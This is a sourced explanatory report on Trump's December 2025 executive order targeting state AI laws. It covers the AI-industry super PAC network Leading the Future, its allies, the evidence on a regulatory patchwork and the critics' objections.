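# Leading the Future's support for Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

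## What the executive order says and how it came about

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state artificial intelligence (AI) laws in court, the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it judges "onerous", and two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would replace many of the state ones. Several trade and free-market groups welcomed the order, as did Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, and Greg and Anna Brockman.

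State legislatures had introduced over 1,000 AI bills by the time the order was signed, according to a White House fact sheet released that day, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That figure includes bills that did not pass. Supporters of the order call the result a patchwork and want Congress to replace it with a national framework, a single set of federal rules.

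### Preemption and the limits of an executive order

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Courts also find implied preemption where Congress wrote no such clause. *Federal Preemption* (2019), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes two forms of it. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state rules. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve.

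All of these need a federal law to displace state law, either a statute or a regulation issued under one. In December 2025 the United States had no general AI statute. Trump presented the order as a stopgap until "a national standard exists".

An executive order cannot substitute for the missing statute. According to a separate Congressional Research Service brief, executive orders draw on powers that the Constitution gives the president and powers that Congress has delegated. An order that stays within those powers has the force of law, and agencies must follow it. But Executive Order 14365 cites no statute that would let a president cancel a state's AI law, and Colorado's AI statute did not change when the order was issued. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) says the order is not self-executing, meaning that agencies must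 act before anything changes, and that state laws will probably stay in effect even if the federal government sues. Gibson Dunn's client note *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* advises businesses to plan to keep complying with those laws.

### Two failed attempts in Congress

Trump signed the order after Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws. Republicans first put a moratorium, a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, in the 2025 budget bill. The House passed it, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium* (2025). In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, championed a version that would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and taking money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for extending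 internet access.

Senator Maria Cantwell, an opponent of the pause and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the choice this way in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some Republicans also objected that the pause put popular internet grants at risk, and some thought their own states had AI rules worth keeping. Cantwell's release lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

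Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. She then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025.

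IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* contrasts Trump's open advocacy in the autumn with that summer, when he had made no direct public statement about the moratorium. On 18 November, Trump posted on Truth Social that overregulation by the states was threatening AI investment. The next day, the administration circulated a six-page draft order under a blunter title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had a role in most of the agency work the draft called for, and judged that an order would have "far less teeth than legislation".

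The full text of the draft soon leaked. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* published it and pointed out that one of the draft's legal theories, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, closely resembled an argument Andreessen Horowitz had made in September.

Sacks was also pursuing legislation. He and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a push to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the aim was to stave off emerging regulation in New York and California. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), the draft order seemed to be on hold during this period.

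On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) treated the remark as a sign of defeat. The bill's compromise text, more than 3,000 pages long, left preemption out after what MeriTalk called strong bipartisan resistance. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

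### The complaints, and the laws behind them

The signed order (Federal Register, 2025) opens with three complaints about state AI laws: that they create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; that they increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and that they sometimes regulate conduct beyond the state's borders, and so intrude on interstate commerce.

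Trump names only one state's law as an example, Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination". He writes that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

The law is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which covers "high-risk" AI systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, lending, housing, insurance, education and health care. Companies that develop or use these systems must take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Companies that use them must also assess their impact. For instance, a company that screened job applicants with AI would have had to tell them so before the decision, give rejected applicants the main reasons, and let them correct wrong personal data and appeal.

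The statute is narrower than Trump's description of it. His quotation leaves out the first word of the statute's definition of algorithmic discrimination, "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Under the full definition, a difference in outcomes between groups is not enough by itself to count. The statute also imposes a duty of care rather than the outright ban the order describes. Trump's concern still has some basis, because an accurate model can produce an uneven impact that discrimination law forbids, and a company might adjust the model's outputs to be safe.

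None of these duties had begun when Trump signed. Colorado had already moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, as Byte Back (2026) reported. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), keeps rights to notice, correction and human review, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. CFO Dive noted that it drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination.

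The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main AI safety law and deals instead with catastrophic risk. It became law on 29 September 2025. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

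SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees in safety roles who report serious dangers. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the publication and reporting rules. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

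### The instructions to federal agencies

The order sets deadlines for most of its tasks. These run from the day of signing, except the deadline for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Establish an AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
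| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice that bars states with such laws from BEAD non-deployment funds | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Review whether other discretionary grants can carry similar conditions | None |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
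| 7 | Federal Trade Commission chairman | Issue a policy statement on deception and AI models | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Prepare a legislative recommendation for a federal framework | None |

The Task Force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the policy in section 2. That policy is to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A court will not strike down a state law for being inconsistent with a president's policy, so section 3 also lists grounds for the lawsuits. The Task Force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment". Whether these theories would succeed in court was disputed from the start.

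Much of the rest of the order depends on the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws. The evaluation is to identify laws to refer to the Task Force, and it determines which states lose broadband money. The FCC's deadline runs from its publication, so a delay at Commerce delays the FCC too. The order never defines "onerous", but it requires Commerce to identify, at a minimum, laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures in breach of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. A law such as SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure duties, is an obvious candidate for the second category.

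The funding bar in section 5 revives the moratorium's use of BEAD money on a smaller scale. It covers only non-deployment funds, which are left over for uses other than building networks, and applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". For other discretionary grants, agencies must determine whether they may require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law. A state that already has one would instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs, so the federal government could stop enforcement during that time without winning a lawsuit.

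Sections 6 and 7 seek to preempt state laws through the powers of existing regulators. The FCC must consider whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, must explain when its governing statute preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The reasoning is a form of conflict preemption. It holds that a company cannot obey both state and federal law if a state requires it to alter a true answer, because doing so would deceive customers, which federal law forbids.

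### The exceptions in section 8(b)

Section 8 directs the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (Sacks) and the president's assistant for science and technology to propose to Congress a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. Under subsection (b), the proposal must not preempt state laws on child safety, AI computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), the state government's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined".

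Section 8(b) applies these exceptions only to "the legislative recommendation called for in subsection (a)", and no other section repeats or refers to them. The Task Force may therefore sue over a child safety law that it considers inconsistent with the section 2 policy, though such a lawsuit might be politically unattractive. Commerce may also list the law as onerous, and the state would then lose its non-deployment funds. Trump does write in section 1 that children should be protected, but that passage also describes the future national framework. Many readers nonetheless took the exceptions to cover the whole order. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, for example, describes states turning to rules for companion chatbots as a safer course because the order "explicitly exempts child safety measures from its preemption framework".

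Even these limited exceptions were added late. Section 8 of the November draft asked for a recommendation to preempt conflicting state laws and included no exemptions. The draft's wording comes from *Rumored Trump EO*, a forum user's transcription of the leaked PDF, made with ChatGPT and only quickly checked. Small differences from the final text may therefore be transcription errors, but a whole missing subsection is less likely to be one.

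The draft was also harsher than the signed order. It criticized California's SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk". Those last four words are in SB 53, but they come from a finding about what smaller developers' models might do in the future, which the act leaves to later legislation. The signed order does not mention California, and it drops a passage that blamed state laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

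The operative sections changed much less. The draft directed the Task Force to challenge "State AI laws" in general, while the final text limits it to those inconsistent with the section 2 policy. The final text also lets Commerce name state laws that promote innovation, in addition to onerous ones. The only change to the rule on BEAD money was the addition of "onerous" before "AI laws".

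## Why Leading the Future and its allies backed the order

Leading the Future had been campaigning against differing state AI rules for more than three months when Trump signed the order. The network launched in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments. Its launch announcement, reprinted as Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists supporters including Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans (Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president), the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

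### The network and its money

Two strategists with ties to opposite parties run the network. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Republican candidates and committees. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Chuck Schumer, now the Senate Democratic leader, and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose success Leading the Future hopes to repeat. Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, in 2024, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

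The network spends in Republican primaries through American Mission and in Democratic ones through Think Big. Leading the Future gave each group $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to election filings cited in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. By then the network said it had raised more than $140 million. The main super PAC took in $25 million that quarter, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

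Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure of over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes money from the AI developer Anthropic, which gave $20 million to the rival network Public First, so it overstates what opponents of state regulation received from the industry.

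Build American AI is a nonprofit that runs advertisements about policy and, unlike the super PACs, which focus on candidates, does not have to disclose its donors. When it was announced in October 2025, it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). By late August 2026, it had about $50 million, and its next campaign was in support of data centres, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

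### What the network wanted before the order

The August 2025 mission statement commits the network to fighting any policy that would hold back innovation, slow the spread of AI's benefits or help China overtake the United States in AI, along with the politicians who support such policies. It does not mention preemption, but Moffatt and Vlasto promised in a statement to The Wall Street Journal to be a "counterforce" to people who wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation". Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the ten-year moratorium that the Senate struck out in July 2025.

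On 24 November 2025, five days after the draft order began to circulate, Build American AI launched a $10 million campaign of television, digital and social media advertisements. The campaign aimed to get Congress to override state laws, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing uniform national policy* (2025). Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, described the goal as "a uniform national approach to AI", which Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-backed super PAC pours millions into fighting state AI regulations* interpreted as overriding some of the stricter state proposals.

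Vlasto has since denied that the network opposes state laws as such. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto pointed to its support for the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for advanced AI. The network supported that law only after Governor Kathy Hochul weakened its reporting requirements and penalties and brought it closer to California's law. It also spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill who had pushed for a stronger version. The network therefore seems to object to strict or conflicting state laws but accept light ones that resemble each other.

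In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) points out that OpenAI's president helps to fund a super PAC that wants to preempt state laws, while the company's top strategist favours working state by state, an approach the strategist calls "reverse federalism".

### Build American AI's statement

The network's documented praise for the order came from its advocacy arm, not from Moffatt, Vlasto or the super PAC itself. Leamer called the order "balanced" and said it still let states protect consumers.

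That is partly right. The order repeals no state law, and its measures concern "State AI laws". The order does not define that term, but a general consumer protection statute would not normally count as one. A state could therefore still sue a company that used AI to defraud its customers.

The claim is much weaker for consumer protections written specifically for AI. Section 8(b) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, lists no exception for them, and the exceptions it does list apply only to the proposal to Congress. Colorado's law, the only state law that Trump criticizes by name, consisted largely of such protections.

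"Balanced" is even harder to defend, because the order threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of funds but puts no new duty on AI developers. The closest it comes to a safeguard is a disclosure standard that the FCC must consider adopting, which would override conflicting state standards.

David Sacks offered a similar reassurance at the signing, saying that child safety rules would stay and that the administration would push back on "the most onerous examples of state regulations" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sacks was describing how the administration meant to use the order, but the text would allow it to go further.

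### The allies' reactions

Most of the allied groups said that Trump was right to act and that Congress had to finish the job. They differed in which point they stressed, and some had reservations about the order's methods.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, was among the most enthusiastic about the order itself. In its statement *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, policy director Patrick Hedger applauded Trump and welcomed the order's attention to the First Amendment. The statement also overstated the order's force. It says the order "would preempt overly burdensome state rules" and tasks the FCC with developing transparency rules, but the order preempts nothing on its own and only requires the FCC to decide whether to adopt a standard.

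TechNet, an association of technology executives, called the order "an important step". In its statement, TechNet used a title for the order very close to that of the leaked November draft, so it may have written part of the statement before seeing the final version of the order.

Marc Andreessen had a stake in the outcome as an investor and donor. The order's interstate commerce theory resembled the one his firm had put forward. SiliconANGLE expected people to see the order as a major win for AI firms and investors who had lobbied against tighter regulation.

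Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, valued the order mainly as pressure on Congress. In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, Castro (2025) called it "both prudent and justified" while Congress failed to act, and wrote that it "raises the cost of federal inaction". He also praised the exceptions for child safety and state procurement as a sign that a national framework would leave room for the states, which is accurate as a description of the future framework.

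Two broader business groups took a similar position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) commended Trump and called it essential that Congress make the policy permanent. In *Trump Limits States' Powers on AI*, the National Association of Manufacturers also supported the administration's approach and asked Congress to codify it. Its members mostly use AI rather than develop it, and 51% of the manufacturers in a survey it cites already had AI in their operations. The association asked for rules aimed at specific uses and well-identified risks.

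The Consumer Choice Center, a free-market advocacy group, emphasized the order's limits more. In *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*, the group's head of emerging technology, James Czerniawski, welcomed the order but called it "ultimately a bridge" because executive orders cannot create a stable, long-term framework. He also objected to New York, California, Colorado and Illinois setting standards that spread to the other states.

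The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, chiefly praised the prospect of a federal law. Mahmood (2025), in *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework*, wanted that law to address concerns about children and workers and to promote transparency in AI development. The institute's follow-up, *An America First Federal AI Framework*, separates protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". The order divides them differently, since it tells the Commerce Department to identify state disclosure laws that may violate the Constitution.

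The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, was the most critical of the allies. In *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025), the group's analyst Juan Londoño supported the order's goal and approved of a task force that would sue only over laws that are already unlawful. But he called the funding conditions a "worrisome weaponization of federal grants" and warned that letting the FTC judge "truthful outputs" could threaten free speech. He also urged the administration not to stretch the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits state interference with interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. These objections cover much of what the order does before Congress acts.

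### The case against a patchwork

The supporters' shared argument is that differing state rules raise costs, that these costs fall hardest on start-ups, and that slower American firms help China, so a single federal rule would be better. Fortune's commentary *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) makes all of these arguments, using the example of a company that sells a hiring tool. California requires anti-bias testing and four years of records, Colorado's law called for impact assessments, and New York City requires an independent bias audit with its own notices. Each place also defines the key terms differently, so the company must analyse the same product several times.

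State AI laws do differ, and the differences have grown since the order. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that Washington joined California and Oregon in passing a chatbot law that aims to protect minors, while Georgia's bill also covered chatbots embedded in other platforms. Nobody has established how much such differences cost.

The Fortune commentary opens with PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, spent over $344,000 per project and later went out of business. The figures come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023), a study of the company's projects in the United States, the European Union and Asia. Many of the obstacles were differences between countries. Another was that China did not yet have the relevant regulations, so PerceptIn could not budget for compliance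 there and had to write its own testing plan. The case shows that unclear regulation can ruin a small company, but it is very limited evidence about American state AI laws.

Two of the commentary's other numbers have similar problems. It attributes the idea of a "compliance trap" to Harvard Kennedy School researchers, but the idea appears to come from an article about PerceptIn in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back*. That article also cites a European Union estimate of 17.6%, which may be the source of the commentary's claim that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. The commentary also says that tripling fixed compliance costs would turn a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. With revenue unchanged, that would happen only if compliance already consumed 10% of revenue.

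The largest estimates come from the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) start from a Common Sense Institute study, which projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of its 2024 law. The Chamber then modelled the same requirements nationwide. If the requirements slowed small businesses' AI investment by 0.17%, the country might lose 92,000 jobs. If they cut productivity by 1%, as the institute projected for Colorado, the loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP.

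These projections are for a law that had not taken effect and that Colorado has since replaced. The Chamber also modelled one set of rules applied everywhere, so its results estimate the cost of strict rules, not the cost of rules that differ from state to state. A federal law copied from Colorado's would do the same damage in the Chamber's model. The Chamber's survey evidence is more relevant, although it measures worry rather than cost. In the survey, 65% of small businesses were worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local laws.

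California's figures are better grounded, though they are still forecasts. According to AEI, state economists estimated that a risk assessment under the state's new privacy rules would take a business 120 hours in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or about $6,800 in total. Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of the wider package, including privacy and cybersecurity requirements, at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business. They suggest that the 29.2 million small businesses outside California would also face significant costs to operate there. But the state's economists counted only 52,326 businesses that its privacy act covers.

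Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* reports that economists criticized the official figures as underestimates, and that even the agency expected the rules on automated decisions to cost start-ups tens of thousands of dollars. But these are the costs of complying with one state's rules. None of these estimates measures the cost of a patchwork, which would require comparing companies that follow several differing laws with companies that follow a single law of similar strictness. The App Association, which represents small software developers and warns of heavy costs, conceded to S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

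The logic of the claim about start-ups is sound. A three-person company and a thousand-person company may need the same legal analysis, and the larger one can spread the expense over more sales. Whether start-ups face this burden depends on the law. The strictest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large developers, so few start-ups would face them, but laws on hiring or lending tools can reach much smaller companies. The Fortune commentary adds that state rules protect the technology giants from competition, but this does not explain why OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, supported a moratorium on those rules.

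The evidence on China is thinner. Senator Ted Cruz said at the signing that the values of whichever country won the AI race would shape the technology everywhere. That is a reason to care who wins, but it does not show that state laws are slowing American companies enough to affect the result. The Fortune commentary contrasts the American patchwork of state laws with China's "unified national framework", but PerceptIn, its main example, found the Chinese rules too vague to budget for.

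Even if the rest of the argument holds, a single federal rule is better only if its content is good. A strict rule could cost companies more than several light state laws, and a weak one could remove state protections without replacing them. States can also reduce the differences between their laws, as New York did when it moved the RAISE Act closer to California's law.

### Bills and laws

Supporters usually illustrate the patchwork by citing the number of bills states have introduced. The White House and TechNet put the number at more than 1,000 for 2025, and the Fortune commentary put it at more than 1,200. Most of those bills never became law, so companies don't have to comply with them.

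| Source | Bills counted | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune commentary | More than 1,200 in 2025 | At least 145 |
| Institute for Family Studies | 1,136 in 2025 | 136 |
| UC Davis | 1,116 from 2020 to 2025 | 175 |

Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?*, from a conservative think tank, found that only 26 of the 136 laws directly regulated AI companies. Databases also differ in what they count as an AI bill. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* excluded nearly 400 of about 1,500 bills in a widely used database because they had nothing to do with AI, which helps explain why its six-year total is lower than other counts for a single year. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) used another database, with 1,065 bills active in 2025, and also concluded that very few became law. *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would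 hobble innovation”* estimates that at most about 40 proposals a year matter for developers of the most advanced models, and that the vast majority of those fail.

The supporters could be right even if the count is low, because one demanding law in a large state can affect companies everywhere. Crenshaw and Richards argue that companies operating nationwide are in effect bound by the strictest state's rules. If so, the companies' burden comes mainly from that state's law and less from having to follow fifty different ones.

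### What the order gave the network

The order wrote the network's objection to a patchwork of state AI laws into federal policy. It also committed the White House to drafting the preemptive federal law that Build American AI had been advertising for.

Vlasto describes the network's goal as a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI", which requires an act of Congress. The order could not create that framework, and a later president could revoke the order. A statute would last longer, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Republicans had. The network therefore needed Democrats, which is one practical reason to finance candidates from both parties.

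This strategy had already caused a quarrel with the White House. Trump's officials were angry that the network had launched without consulting them and that it might help Democrats win back seats in Congress. In October 2025 a White House official told NBC News that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing, and that its donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world" (quoted in *White House warns Silicon Valley donors over bipartisan AI super PAC*). Build American AI praised Trump's order less than two months later.

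Leading the Future and the administration agreed about state laws, but the administration's allies still wanted their own political group. In March 2026 Sacks welcomed Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit led by Trump's former deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich. The group claimed to have $100 million to promote the president's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of any election spending by the group.

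## What the critics argued

Many critics of the order agreed that differing state AI laws can be a burden, and some wanted Congress to replace them eventually. They objected that Trump was attacking the state laws before any federal protections existed.

### No federal rules to replace the state ones

In *Statement on Trump’s Executive Order on Blocking State AI Laws*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Whittaker argued that Congress should agree on lasting safety standards for AI development before dealing with the patchwork of state laws. Whittaker predicted that the order would slow innovation because legal disputes would leave companies without clear rules.

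Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies developed the argument further in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. Mehta called preemption "a worthwhile goal" and expected differences between state laws to become a bigger problem, but saw little evidence that they were already slowing AI development. Mehta argued that the administration therefore had time to write federal rules and pair them with preemption, and warned that removing state protections first could make Americans more suspicious of AI and slower to adopt it, while China was investing heavily in adoption.

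Mehta also cites Congress's failure to pass a general privacy law after more than 20 years of work as a reason to doubt promises of future AI legislation. The example also helps the order's supporters, because states meanwhile built a patchwork of privacy laws that Mehta agrees is a significant burden on small companies. Waiting for Congress could have the same result for AI.

Supporters replied that the order threatened fewer laws than critics feared. Power 107's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump’s EO punishing state AI guardrails* reports that David Sacks called it "not that framework itself, or an amnesty or moratorium" and said the administration would not challenge every state AI law. TechNet expected states to keep "a vital role". Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* quotes Trump's argument that companies could not cope with "50 different approvals from 50 different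 states". But neither Colorado's law nor California's SB 53 requires a company to get approval before it releases a model.

Sarah Gardner, who runs the child safety group Heat Initiative, called states "the only effective line of defense against AI harms" in a New York Times interview quoted by Futurism. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, doubted in *AI executive order still puts children at risk* (2025) that the administration would spare child safety laws. It argued that supporters of the failed preemption proposal in Congress had also promised an exemption, yet the proposal would still have overridden state limits on addictive algorithms.

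Sacks's promise to protect child safety was narrower than it sounded. According to *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, he wrote that preemption would not apply to "generally applicable state laws", such as those that make online platforms protect children from predators. A law written specifically for AI chatbots might not qualify. The order's child safety exception also applies only to the proposal to Congress, and the think tank noted that the drafters could easily have extended it to lawsuits and funding. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department backed the AI company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. That ban is not specific to children, but it is similar to the laws these groups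 wanted to keep.

### Overriding the states and Congress

Democrats in Congress argued that Trump lacked the authority to make this decision. Don Beyer of Virginia, co-chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, said the order violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota called the order "dangerous, and most likely illegal", Power 107 reported. In a statement, the Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee (2025), a North Carolina Democrat, called it "an overreach of executive authority".

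Several Republican governors objected to the order. Utah's Spencer Cox wanted a different executive order that did not bar state laws, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Washington Examiner (2025) reported that Florida's Ron DeSantis, who had just proposed an AI bill of rights for the state, wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", although Congress theoretically could. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed it. Truthout's *Why Are Dem Governors Staying Silent About Trump’s Attack* found Democratic governors quieter, though California's Gavin Newsom accused Trump and Sacks of "running a con".

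Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president about preemption. That week, populists in Trump's movement had sent the White House two alternative drafts of the order, without success.

NetChoice's Patrick Hedger defended federal control by calling the federal government "the appropriate regulator to govern interstate commerce", according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025). This is a good argument for an act of Congress, but the Constitution gives the commerce power to Congress, not the president. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) gave a better reply in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They argued that the Constitution limits state laws even when Congress has done nothing, so states cannot treat its inaction as permission to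 pass any law they like.

Congress's two refusals settle less than the critics suggested. When the Senate struck out the moratorium, it left the law unchanged and gave state AI laws no new protection from a constitutional challenge. The Tenth Amendment argument is also limited. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, expected states to invoke the anti-commandeering rule, which bars the federal government from ordering states to make or enforce laws, but the order gives instructions only to federal officials. After the signing, DeSantis said he was not concerned because the order "doesn't apply against the states directly".

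By the afternoon after the signing, Power 107 had found no criticism of the order from some of the moratorium's best-known Republican opponents: senators Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson and representatives Chip Roy, Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene. Hawley had called the defence bill's preemption proposal "a terrible provision" a week earlier. Less than a day of silence is weak evidence that they had changed their minds. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, wrote that Trump was right about the need for federal standards and that she would work with him on the framework.

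### The donors

Other critics attributed the order to money from technology companies. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote in *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish* that big technology companies had spent at least $1.1 billion on campaign contributions and lobbying during and since the last election cycle. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said the White House listened only to chief executives "who fund ballrooms", a reference to technology companies' donations to Trump's new White House ballroom. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said the industry had "finally received the return on its ample investment in Donald Trump" (Common Dreams, 2025).

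The spending shows that the industry sought influence, but not that donations produced the order. The $1.1 billion is the industry's total political spending, not its spending on preemption. The order's commerce argument resembles one that Andreessen Horowitz published in September, which is more specific evidence of influence, although other commentators had made the argument too. Trump's stated reason was competition with China, which he said would have only one winner.

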